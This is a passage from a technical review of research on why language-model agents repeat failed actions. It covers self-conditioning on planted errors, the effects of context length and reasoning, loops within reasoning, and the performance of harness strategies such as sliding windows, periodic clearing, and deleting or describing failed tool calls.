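### Stronger models and their own wrong answers

Much stronger models also do worse when their earlier mistakes are in the context. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) built conversations in which a user asks a question, the assistant gives a wrong answer, and the user asks the same question again. They wrote the wrong answers themselves and repeated the exchange up to ten times. In another version, the user suggests the wrong answer.

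On 43 spatial reasoning problems, the planted answer was usually the model's own most common mistake. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model | No wrong answer in context | Two earlier wrong answers by the assistant | Wrong answer suggested by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |

Nam and colleagues summarize this as a 38% drop in performance. That is a relative figure, averaged over the models and both versions; the average loss is about 21 percentage points. The models differed widely. When the errors were presented as the model's own, Sonnet 4.6 lost only 5 points and GPT-4.1 lost 29. On programming problems, the average drop was 40% (36% after five wrong answers by the assistant and 45% after a wrong suggestion by the user). For that test, the researchers chose problems that each model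 had failed on its first try, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary programming tasks.

Accuracy fell further with more earlier mistakes. In the detailed results, which cover three small open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, one earlier mistake lowered accuracy by 10–42% and five lowered it by 24–62%. Nam and colleagues report similar trends in the proprietary models.

A drop in accuracy might only mean that a planted wrong answer confused the model, so a more direct test of copying checked how often the model's wrong answers matched the planted one. The test used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. If a model ignored the planted mistake, about a third of its wrong answers should match it by chance. Across seven open models, 45–87% of wrong answers matched after two planted mistakes and 75–99% after ten. The researchers had picked the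 planted mistakes at random from the wrong options, so models reaching the same wrong answers on their own can't explain the matches.

Sonnet 4.6 can copy its earlier answers heavily even though its loss in accuracy was small. When its five previous answers to a programming problem were all the same *correct* solution, it gave the same answer in all 50 attempts on three of five problems, and that answer always followed the planted approach. Without the earlier answers, it had written between 3 and 27 different programs for these problems. A stronger model may copy readily but be better at noticing which answers are wrong. The programming and spatial tasks differ too much to establish this.

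The user in these conversations never says that the answer was wrong, so the experiment doesn't replicate Gumaan's probe. It is closest to the neutral reply in that probe. It therefore gives evidence that something like the surface-form term exists in large models, but not that this term outweighs the effect of an error message. A model also has some reason to keep its answer when the user doesn't object.

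### Larger agents after a tool error

Later tests do include error messages, and the larger models in them often fail to repeat a failed call when they should. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested six open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters on temporary errors, such as a briefly unavailable service, where the right response was to make the same call again. Five of the models did so in at most 37% of cases, including one that never did, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 98%. With errors that the agent could not fix, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped calling the tool 95% of the time. These results show that a single recorded failure doesn't make a repeat inevitable in models of this size. But the tests don't compare the call's probability before and after the failure, so the failure could still have made a repeat more likely.

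Results from other benchmarks are similar. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), tools time out at random, and frontier models usually retry, which is the right response. GPT-OSS 20B never retried immediately and abandoned correct ideas as a result. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) classifies what agents do right after a tool fails. In one framework they mostly switched to a different tool, and in two others they tended to finish without another call. Calling the same tool again was not the typical response in any of the three, even counting calls with corrected arguments.

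Results from longer runs look less reassuring. Woo and colleagues also tested a coding agent on six tasks in which a data service refused access. One request was enough to discover the refusal, but the agent made an average of 7.7 requests with Qwen3-8B and 3.8 with Qwen3-32B. Six tasks is a very small sample, and some of the requests may have differed from one another. By the third or fourth refusal, the transcript also contains several failed requests and much more text than in a test of a single error, so copying, context length and re-derivation could each explain the extra requests.

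## Separating the effect of a long context from the effect of what it contains

In a real run, recorded failures accumulate as the transcript gets longer, because every round adds both text and a record of what the agent did. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and measured the share of each transcript taken up by failed actions and their error messages. The agent succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failures and in 6.7% of runs where failures made up at least 40% of the transcript. The recorded failures may have caused part of that gap, but harder tasks would also produce both more failures and a lower success rate.

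A researcher can separate the effect of a context's length from the effect of its contents by writing the history instead of letting the model produce it. The researcher can then vary the errors while keeping the length fixed, or vary the length while keeping everything else fixed. Length alone lowers performance on ordinary problems. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five models fell by 13.9% to 85% as their inputs grew, even though they could retrieve all the relevant information. Performance fell by a similar amount when that information came immediately before the question.

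### A running sum with a rewritten history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measures the effect of a model's own errors with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The context begins with a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the user supplies a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and answers with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the model should answer 88 and then 57.

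Sinha and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Small error rates can produce such a result without any decline. If a model gets each turn right with probability $p$, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half after

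$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

turns, which is 69 turns for $p = 0.99$ and 15 turns for $p = 0.955$. But accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on. An old mistake does not automatically cause this, because the score for a turn depends only on whether the model added the right number to its previous total.

To find the reason, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format and chose what share of them was wrong. A history with no wrong answers is a "healed" one. If $A_1$ is the accuracy on turn 1, and $A_{100}(e)$ is the accuracy on turn 100 after a history with error rate $e$, the decline splits into two parts:

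$$A_1 - A_{100}(e) = \underbrace{A_1 - A_{100}(0)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(e)}_{\text{earlier errors}}$$

Both the length of the context and the errors in it lowered accuracy. Accuracy on turn 100 was below its initial value even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the error rate in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the decline due to earlier errors self-conditioning.

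Larger models lost much less accuracy as the context grew. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect on turn 100 after a healed history, but they still became less accurate as the error rate in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this decline has the same origin as learning from examples in the prompt. A larger model is better at producing the most likely continuation of its context, and after many mistakes that continuation may be another mistake.

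If a model corrected an old mistake and reported the true total, the scoring would count that as an error. Such corrections probably explain few of the errors, because they usually require adding many numbers again, and without written reasoning even the largest of these models could not reliably add more than six in one turn.

Self-conditioning is broader than looping. In the running-sum task, each turn calls for a new total, so copying the wrong answer from turn 40 would rarely produce the answer the model gives on turn 100. The model becomes more error-prone in general, much as a reader who finds mistakes in a log would expect more of them. An agent's errors can include repeating a failed action, but the running-sum task doesn't show that any particular failed action becomes more likely.

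If old errors cause new ones, a model that sees fewer old errors should do better. Sinha and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 12B with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. The smaller the window, the longer the model stayed accurate. But the window removes text as well as errors, so we can't tell from this test which removal helped. The task also suits a sliding window unusually well, because the model needs only the dictionary, the latest total and the next word, whereas an agent may need to know what it tried fifty steps ago. Asking the model to recheck its total on every turn gave mixed results. It helped the Gemma models early on, but the extra text filled their context sooner.

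Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in agents by reading annotated failures from three benchmarks. They estimate that something similar occurred in 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop (a simulated online store), and about 20% in GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants). One WebShop run was annotated as an "endless loop of query reformulation and paging through irrelevant results". These percentages are rough because they rest on human judgment, and the cause of a repeat can't be determined from logs alone.

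### Planted failures in an agent's run

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of an agent's history more directly. They stopped ALFWorld runs at a quarter or half of their length and inserted one to three turns of either invalid actions with error messages or neutral text of the same length. The agent then continued from the same state with the same number of actions left. The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points, first for the earlier stopping point and then for the later one.

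| Turns inserted | Failures | Neutral text | Extra loss from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7, −4.3 | −0.9, −2.3 | 3.8, 2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7, −6.0 | −3.8, −3.0 | 1.9, 3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2, −8.8 | −5.6, −5.9 | 2.6, 2.9 |

The planted failures lowered performance more than neutral text did in every comparison, but the extra loss did not clearly grow with the number of failures. The loss from neutral text did grow with the number of turns, and at three turns it made up about two thirds of the total loss. Some of the loss from neutral text may come from the interruption rather than the added length. Even the largest total loss is far smaller than the 33-point gap between natural runs, but three planted failures are a milder treatment than a transcript made up mostly of failures.

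In programming, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that a small code model scored 6.1 percentage points lower when it saw its own failed program, but no lower when it saw a comparable amount of code from other, solved problems. The solved examples were both correct and from other tasks, so this comparison cannot show which difference matters. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did better when they retried without seeing their failed programs, but this advantage disappeared at 7 billion.

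Healing a history is also more complicated for an agent than for a model that adds numbers, because it isolates the effect of length only if the corrected record matches the environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that the running sum has no environment, so correcting the record leaves no mistake behind. They took agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning task and rewrote the transcript to show the right value, but left the wrong one in the plan. The share of upcoming entries that the agents then got right fell from 50% to 44%.

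### What thinking changes

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. On turn 100, these models were about as accurate when all the earlier answers in their context were wrong as when all were correct.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that thinking models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The second is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn more independently. The reasoning that the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

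Following an instruction to think step by step did not by itself stop Gemma 3 models from self-conditioning, even when the invented history included reasoning that matched its answers. When the researchers removed the earlier reasoning, the models stopped reasoning even though the instruction remained, apparently because they treated their own earlier answers, now without reasoning, as examples of how to reply.

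The correct explanation matters for agents such as Codex, which keep the model's reasoning in the context between tool calls. These agents would lose the protection within a task if it comes from deleting old reasoning, but not if it comes from training. Sinha and colleagues did not vary deletion and training separately.

Long contexts also weaken models' reasoning, even when the added text is irrelevant. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on the same problems with and without irrelevant material, such as passages from Shakespeare's plays. On 400 olympiad math problems, the Shakespeare passages shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning from 28,771 to 16,415 tokens and lowered its accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8%. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning shortened the most, by 74%, on science questions that followed one unrelated exchange, but its accuracy fell by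 less than a percentage point. In a more detailed test on math problems, accuracy fell mainly on the harder ones.

Most of the missing reasoning would have come after the model found a first answer, when it normally checks its work. To test whether the context was suppressing these checks, Rodionov and colleagues took almost finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, cut the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases without irrelevant text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it in front of the same reasoning. The share of continuations containing "wait", which often begins a check, fell from 11% to 5%.

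Prompting the model to check its work recovered most of the lost accuracy only when the irrelevant text was removed first. When Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of Gemma 4 31B's reasoning, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the irrelevant text in place, and to 71.8% when they removed that text before adding the prompt. The model reached 72.7% on the problems alone.

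None of these contexts came from an agent's run. But a model that checks less is presumably less likely to notice that it has already tried a command, so thinking may do the least to prevent repetition when an agent's transcript is longest. The running sum does not test this, because its 100 turns are very short.

### Loops inside the reasoning

The reasoning that helps a model ignore old mistakes is itself a long text, and the model can get stuck in a loop while writing it. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of digits or solving the Tower of Hanoi. Qwen3-8B looped on 29.3% of them. Repeated digits were common in every kind of model, but repeated sentences occurred mostly in reasoning models. Qwen3-8B repeated sentences in 10.4% of its responses, compared with 1.7% for its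 base version, which had not learned to reason this way. Claude Opus 4.1 looped less often, on 4.7% of problems with thinking and 6.7% without.

So a Qwen3 model can be unaffected by wrong answers from earlier turns and still get stuck in a loop within one turn. This fits the idea that deleting old reasoning protects the model, since nothing deletes the reasoning while the model is still writing it. The support is weak, though, because Duan and colleagues chose the problems because they tend to cause loops.

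The model usually returned to the same ideas before it repeated the same words. Duan and colleagues sorted sentences into 200 groups by the network's internal activity and found that the model was already cycling through a few groups while its wording still varied. On average, a detector based on this activity flagged loops more than 1,300 tokens before the verbatim repetition began, but it missed 24% to 36% of loops, depending on the model, and raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. Once the wording repeated, the model paid more attention to the repeated text and its next-token predictions became almost certain. This order supports the suggestion that many loops begin with re-derivation and then continue through copying.

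Pipis and colleagues give one reason why a model might keep returning to the same idea. Suppose that in the training data, the next action is the correct step with probability 0.7 and a return to the start with probability 0.3, but the model can't distinguish the correct step from four others. Its best prediction splits the 0.7 evenly among the five steps, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start still has probability 0.3, so it is now the most likely choice and greedy decoding picks it every time. In general, an easy action keeps its probability $p$, while each of $n$ indistinguishable steps gets $(1-p)/n$. Pipis and colleagues trained a small Transformer on a graph puzzle of this kind, and it got stuck in this way.

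The same mechanism would explain why difficult problems cause more loops. Under greedy decoding, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 51% of its responses to hard competition problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones. In one case, Pipis and colleagues gave the text from just before the small model's final loop to the larger model it had been distilled from, which continued without getting stuck. The context alone therefore had not forced the loop, and part of the cause was that the small model had not learned what to do next. An agent that cannot choose between several possible fixes may rerun its tests for the same reason.

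### Harm that remains when the content is replaced

*MOON* showed in navigation experiments that a history can do harm even when its content is meaningless. Clearing the visual history when a policy strayed from its route raised its success rate from 13.7% to 28.6%. Clearing it while the policy was still on its route lowered the success rate from 76.0% to 48.3%, so the history was useful until the policy strayed.

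The researchers then examined 779 points at least ten steps after a deviation and gave the policies several altered histories. The table shows how much each history lowered success compared with a cleared history.

| History given to the policy | Loss in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Full history | 13.2 |
| Full history in shuffled order | 13.0 |
| History from another building | 12.5 |
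| History up to the deviation only | 10.0 |
| Copies of the current view | 8.7 |
| Noise | 7.7 |

Noise caused 58% of the loss. The other 5.5 points depended on the images being real, but hardly on which real images they were. Removing only the images recorded after the deviation recovered about a quarter of the loss. It should have recovered much more if the main thing misleading the policies had been a record of their mistakes.

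The number of tokens doesn't fully explain the harm either, because two of the four policies receive a fixed number of past images, seven or eight. Once the history exceeds that number, lengthening it only spreads the images over more time. The researchers suggest that the policies associate a long history with being on the right route, which remains possible.

Text agents may behave differently. In Gumaan's experiments, removing the text of a failed call but keeping a note that it failed eliminated almost all of the rise in that call's probability, so the content mattered a great deal. However, Gumaan measured the probability of one exact call, while *MOON* measured success over the rest of a run, and a history could affect these through different mechanisms.

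### Recognizing what has come before

To avoid a loop, an agent has to recognize that it has already tried something. Serval (2026) measured this ability separately from others in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record it wrote a running count, a four-character code, the sum of two numbers and a copied token. If the code had already appeared, between 5 and 300 steps earlier, the model had to report a duplicate instead. Serval ran 20 sequences on each of two machines and left the model's answers in the context, including wrong ones.

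On the first machine, runs made their first mistake about duplicates at a rate of 0.19% per step in the first half and 1.1% in the second. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and the error rate for codes and sums stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5%. A long context can therefore impair recognition of earlier items while barely affecting simpler work on the current item.

In the second half, the model missed 4 of 100 duplicates from 5 or 40 steps back, about as few as in the first half, but it missed 20 of 80 from 150 steps back and 8 of 80 from 300 steps back. It also reported 39 of 3,740 new codes as duplicates, up from 1 of 3,860. An agent that misses a duplicate could repeat a call, and one that raises a false alarm could avoid a call it has never tried. Serval's design cannot separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of having more codes to remember.

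Self-conditioning doesn't seem to explain all of the increase. When Serval counted only steps the model reached without making any mistakes, the rate of errors about duplicates still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, although eight errors are too few for a firm conclusion.

The count, which had been perfect, went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record. Errors on codes and sums did not measurably increase. The added text made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100. Listing the codes already seen also broke the count in every run, usually earlier, even though the list was shorter than the irrelevant block. On the second machine, the list reduced errors about duplicates by roughly three quarters. A reminder that helps an agent avoid repeats could therefore disrupt its tracking of other information. Serval's follow-up test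 was inconclusive, so it is unclear which property of the added text caused the count errors.

Another test changed the content of the history but hardly changed its length. Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong value. With a reminder of the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. When the irrelevant blocks were present, the count went wrong over 200 steps in none of the 20 runs with the reminder, but in 19 runs with neutral text of the same length. The test shows how one false entry in a transcript can keep influencing a model long after the original mistake. Continuing from the wrong value is not a loop, however, because the task tells the model to carry the count forward.

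### What a full context does to repetition

These results make it likely that a full context encourages repetition in two ways. Its length makes old attempts harder to recognize and reduces checking, so the agent is more likely to arrive again by reasoning at a call that has already failed. The failures it contains also make further errors more likely, and those errors can be copies. Nam and colleagues, for example, found that most wrong answers matched a mistake planted in the context. Larger models cope better with length, and thinking can remove self-conditioning in short turns, but neither result shows that a thinking agent will avoid loops after hundreds of tool calls.

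None of these experiments counted repeated tool calls while varying length and content independently, so they can't show how much each contributed to the looping in Gemini 2.5 Pro's Pokémon runs. A suitable experiment would either keep the failed call in the `session_timeout` example or replace it with a note, and in each case add either 1,000 or 100,000 tokens of unrelated tool output. If length makes the agent overlook the failure, it should repeat the call more often with 100,000 added tokens than with 1,000, even when only the note remains. If long contexts strengthen copying, keeping the failed call should increase repetition more at 100,000 tokens than at 1,000.

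## What happens when old turns are deleted or rewritten

A harness can delete or rewrite an agent's old turns. Sinha and colleagues found that a sliding window kept a model accurate for longer on running sums. Other edits make an agent repeat itself far more often, so the effect depends on which turns the harness removes and what it leaves behind.

### Five ways to handle the history

Call an action and its result a turn. A harness can handle the earlier turns in at least five ways:

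- Keep every turn.
- Use a sliding window, which keeps only the latest $W$ turns.
- Clear periodically: let the history grow until it would reach $H$ turns, cut it to the latest $L$, and let it grow again.
- Delete each failed call and its error message, and keep everything else.
- Replace each failed call and its error message with a short description of the failure.

Wan and colleagues call periodic clearing "Clip Context". If $r_t$ is turn $t$ and $C_t$ is the set of turns that the harness keeps after it, the rule is

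$$C_t = \begin{cases} \{r_{t-L+1}, \dots, r_t\} & \text{if } |C_{t-1}| + 1 = H \\ C_{t-1} \cup \{r_t\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A sliding window is the special case where $L = W$ and $H = W + 1$, so the harness cuts one turn every time. The table shows which earlier turns are in the agent's context when it chooses each action in a 12-turn run, under a three-turn window and under clearing at $H = 6$ and $L = 1$.

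| Choosing turn | Sliding window | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 4 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| 5 | 2–4 | 1–4 |
| 6 | 3–5 | 1–5 |
| 7 | 4–6 | 6 |
| 8 | 5–7 | 6–7 |
| 9 | 6–8 | 6–8 |
| 10 | 7–9 | 6–9 |
| 11 | 8–10 | 6–10 |
| 12 | 9–11 | 11 |

Clearing leaves between one and five turns in the context over a full cycle (turns 7 to 11). The average is three, the same as for the window.

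Suppose the agent makes the same failing call at turns 4, 5 and 6. At turn 7, the window contains three copies of the call and nothing else. If the agent repeats the call, the new copy pushes out the oldest one, so the window stays full of copies for as long as the loop lasts. With periodic clearing, the agent sees only one copy at turn 7, together with its error message. If it repeats the call anyway, the copies build up again, but at turn 12 it again sees only one. The difference could be large, since in Gumaan's small models the failed call was about 56 times as likely after three recorded failures as after one.

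The price is forgetting. At turn 12, the agent has lost whatever it learned at turn 9, which the window would still contain.

Clearing also takes less computation than a window. A window starts at a different turn each time, so the provider can't reuse its computation for the turns inside it. Between two clearings, the harness only appends, so the provider can reuse its earlier computation. Wan and colleagues found that prompt processing was two to seven times as fast with clearing as with a window.

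### Scores in eight environments

Wan and colleagues compared these methods in eight text environments: a maze, the household game ALFWorld, the simulated store WebShop, a crafting game, and the puzzles FrozenLake, Hangman, 2048 and Rush Hour. They tuned each method separately and chose a six-turn window and clearing from 12 turns down to one, which again give the same average length. In the last column, the same model also writes a summary of the old turns each time the harness clears them. Scores run from 0 to 100.

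| Model | Full history | Window | Clearing | Clearing plus summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Full history scored lowest on average for all three models. Clearing scored highest, but in Llama-3.1-8B it beat the window by only 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors Wan and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B. Adding a summary didn't raise the average for any model. Wan and colleagues conclude that summarization helps agents mainly because it clears old turns, and that the summary itself contributes little.

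Qwen3-8B's score in the maze rose from 39.0 with full history to 83.0 with clearing, which accounts for more than a third of its overall improvement. Each observation in the maze gives the agent's position, the goal and the walls around it, so the agent needs little memory and loses little when the harness clears the history. Without the maze, the average improvement is still about 10 points.

GPT-4o-mini did best with its full history in two environments. In ALFWorld it scored 62.0 with full history, 54.5 with clearing and 52.5 with the window. In WebShop the scores were 45.5, 39.8 and 37.8. An agent has to remember which cupboards it has searched in ALFWorld and which products it has rejected in WebShop, so forgetting should lower scores in both. But Qwen3-8B did better without its full history on the same tasks, so the right choice depends on the model as well as the task. Even the "full"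 history was limited to 50 turns in ALFWorld, where a run could last 120, and to 20 turns in the game 2048, where a run could last 60.

Wan and colleagues compared clearing with the window on Qwen3-8B at four average context lengths, and clearing scored 4.0 to 5.1 points higher each time, so average length doesn't explain its advantage. How much the harness removes at each clearing matters more. When it cut the history from 12 turns to one, the average score was 68.9, compared with 67.1 when it left three turns, 62.1 when it left six and 60.7 when it left eleven. In the maze alone, leaving six turns instead of one lowered the score from 83.0 to 53.0. Too little history also lowers the score, since an agent that only ever saw its latest turn averaged 62.2.

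The best number of turns to keep is different for research tasks, in which an agent gathers facts over many searches. On 128 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, agents answered 29.3% correctly when each clearing left six turns and 25.0% when it left none. Windows of six to twelve turns gave between 23.4% and 25.0%.

### What the scores say about repetition

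A higher score doesn't show that the agent repeated itself less. An agent can also score higher because it reads a short context more carefully, or because the harness removed a false belief along with the turn that contained it. Wan and colleagues didn't report how often agents repeated a call under each method, but they found that their measure of conversational inertia, attention to matching positions in earlier responses, was about 7% lower with clearing.

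Their maze experiment with invented histories provides more direct evidence. Agents that started from the bad history scored 3.1 with a window of six turns and 32.8 with clearing. The window always kept the six latest moves, which were probably imitations of the invented ones, whereas clearing regularly cut the history to one move. In one ALFWorld task, an agent concluded that the task was impossible and repeatedly issued an `exit` command until the harness cleared its history.

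A harness can also search the whole history for the two turns whose observations most resemble the current one and add them to the recent turns in the context. With Qwen3-8B, this lowered the average score from 67.1 to 62.5, at the same average length, and the maze score from 73.0 to 55.5. Wan and colleagues attribute the loss to poor search results. But it also fits the same explanation as the earlier results, because the most similar old turn includes what the agent did the last time it was in this situation, which may be the wrong example if the agent is repeating itself.

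Clearing old turns can also cause repeats. Suppose a call fails at turn 4 and the agent does something else at turns 5 and 6. If only turn 6 remains in the context at turn 7, the agent has no record that the call failed. It may try the call again, perhaps each time the failure is cleared. The agent re-derives the call each time, and these repeats would be much harder to spot in a log than six identical calls in a row.

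### Deleting or describing the failed step

Gumaan directly counted exact repeats, meaning failed actions identical to one that had already failed in the same run. The half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B worked on 24 tasks in the simulated office ToolShed, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. The model chose every call itself, unlike in the earlier probe with planted mistakes. The harness either kept failed calls word for word, deleted them, or described them, for example by noting that attempt 1 called `find_contact` with an argument name the tool didn't recognize.

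| Failed step | Exact repeats among failed actions | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept word for word | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Described | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Deleted | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Deletion was by far the worst. Its repeat rate of 80% is close to the highest possible in such short runs. If the agent's first step succeeds and it then makes the same failing call for the other five of its six steps, four of its five failures are repeats. The runs that looped and the runs that solved the task add up to all 24, so the agent appears to have either solved each task or stayed stuck until the run ended.

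The description halved the repeat rate, but the evidence for this is weaker. The rate fell by 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 2. A description removes the string that the agent could copy, but leaves the task and the tool list that led it to the call. In the run with the most repeats, the agent had to save a converted distance and wrote `content=str(54.6806)`, which the harness rejected. It made this call five times whether the harness kept the failures, deleted them or described them. The description here presumably gave the agent too little information to work out what to change.

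The agent solved eight tasks with each edit, two fewer than with the standard transcript, a difference that could easily be chance. An agent that stops looping still has to find a call that works. About 18% of the agent's actions were sentences where the harness expected a call, such as an announcement that it had canceled a meeting, and no change to the transcript fixes that.

### Why the same context gives the same call

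If the harness deletes a failed call and its error message, an agent that uses greedy decoding will make the same call again. Greedy decoding makes the choice a fixed function of the context, $a = g(C)$, where $a$ is the failed call and $C$ is the context in which the agent chose it. Deletion restores the context to $C$, so the agent chooses $a$ again. If the failed call changed nothing in the environment, it fails again with the same error, the harness deletes it again, and the cycle repeats until the step limit.

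Sampling can break this cycle because the same context can now lead to different calls. If the failing call has probability $p$, the chance that five retries all repeat it is $p^5$. Suppose the agent is choosing between two calls that differ in a single token, and the failing one has probability 0.8 at temperature 1. The chance of five repeats is then 33%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the failing call's probability to 0.94 and the chance of five repeats to 74%. Under greedy decoding, that chance is 100%. With sampling, the agent still learns nothing from the failures, so it is no more likely to choose something else on the fifth retry than on the first.

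This weakens the case for restarting from a clean context, the remedy Gumaan attributes to *Why Retrying Fails*. In the earlier ten-step example, a fresh attempt succeeded 82% of the time. If two fresh attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. But under greedy decoding in an unchanged environment, the second attempt repeats the first, so the chance of success stays at 82%.

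Deleting the record of a failed call made that call much less likely in the probe with planted mistakes, but made repeats more common in the free runs. The results differ because the model would hardly ever have made the planted calls itself, whereas each failed call in the free runs was already its top choice. For such calls, keeping the record reduces repeats overall, even in a very small model, where exact repeats were 31% with the record and 80% without it. Similarly, in games, recording a failure made the model's favored moves less likely.

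### Rewriting failures for larger models

In larger models, a description can have effects that Gumaan's small model doesn't show. Woo and colleagues removed a failed call and its error from the conversation, then described the tool, the arguments and the error in a note at the end of the user's request. They tested this with greedy decoding on 60 invented situations for each kind of error.

After a temporary error, when repeating the call is the right response, Qwen3-8B never repeated it with the original exchange in place and always repeated it when the note replaced the exchange. But the note also led some models to keep calling tools after errors they couldn't fix. With the original exchange, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B stopped in all such cases, but with the note they stopped in 60% and 30%, respectively. Gemma 4 12B and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 still always stopped. The models could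 be copying the extra calls from the note, since it contains the arguments. They could also be deriving the calls again, because a conversation that ends with the user's request looks like one in which the agent still has to act.

Adding an instruction to the note restored correct stopping in both smaller Qwen models, but the problem was worse in Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unfixable errors in the original conversation. It stopped after only 2% when the note replaced the failed exchange, even though the note included an instruction to stop and tell the user. When the harness kept the exchange and added the same note after it as a new message, the model stopped every time. Most of the average advantage of keeping the exchange came from the Llama models. Without them, replacing the exchange worked almost as well as keeping it.

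A rewritten record also has to be accurate. Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents did worse when a mistaken step looked correct in the record. When the mistake was left visible and a note gave the right value, agents got 66% of the next entries right, compared with 51% after an empty note of the same length. The researchers also tested agents in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, after a database change had not gone through. Agents completed 45% of tasks when the message about the change reported a failure and 28% when it falsely reported success. A harness that rewrites an agent's history could accidentally do the same harm by making a failed step look successful.

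### The advice from Manus

In July 2025, before most of these experiments, Ji (2025) described in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* what the agent company Manus had learned from running its product. Ji recommends leaving failed actions and their error messages in the context, because seeing this evidence makes the model less likely to try something similar.

Ji also warns that models imitate the pattern of their own past turns. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions only because the context was full of them. To counter this, the Manus team slightly varied the record of past turns, using different templates, alternative phrasing and small changes in order or formatting.

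Like Codex, Manus saved money by leaving old turns unchanged. Its agent read about 100 tokens for every token it wrote, and with Claude Sonnet, input that the provider had already processed cost a tenth as much as new input. The cheapest way to vary the format is therefore for the harness to choose a format when it first records a turn and leave that turn unchanged afterward.

Ji bases these recommendations on experience, gives no measurements, and says they are not universal truths. Gumaan's free runs partly support the first one. Keeping a failure led to far fewer repeats than deleting it, though perhaps to more than describing it. None of these experiments tested varying the format. Doing so should weaken the copying of whole turns, but an unchanged argument could still be copied. Yan and colleagues found that a pair of repeated tokens reinforced each other even when the words around them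 kept changing.

Another Manus practice reduces the harm from deleting old content. The harness may drop a web page's content from the context as long as it keeps the address, or a document's text as long as it keeps the file path, so the agent can look the information up again. A harness could treat failed calls the same way, by keeping a short description in the context and the full call in a file.

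### Old turns and the latest failure

Clearing old turns raised scores, while deleting the latest failure caused more loops. In the 12-turn example, the agent made the same failing call at turns 4, 5 and 6. Clearing leaves turn 6, so the agent sees only one copy of the call to imitate, along with evidence that it failed, in a context it has never been in before. Deleting the failures removes every copy but also all the evidence that the call fails. This leaves turns 1 to 3, the same context in which the agent chose the call at turn 4.

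Other differences between the experiments could widen the contrast. Wan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 from mostly much larger models and measured scores. Gumaan used greedy decoding with a very small model and counted repeats.

Deleting failed turns can also help. Wang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B partway through ALFWorld runs, removed its most recent failed turns from the history and let it continue. Removing one failed turn raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points, and removing two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The two results come from different sets of runs, and the agents with at least two failed turns to remove may have been the ones already stuck in a loop.

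This deletion happened only once. If the agent made the same call again, the new failure stayed in the transcript, whereas Gumaan's harness deleted every failure as it occurred. The agent may also have completed other steps since the failures, in which case deleting them didn't restore an earlier context. Decoding also included a small penalty on tokens that had already appeared, which makes an exact repeat slightly less likely.

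## What happens when history is summarized

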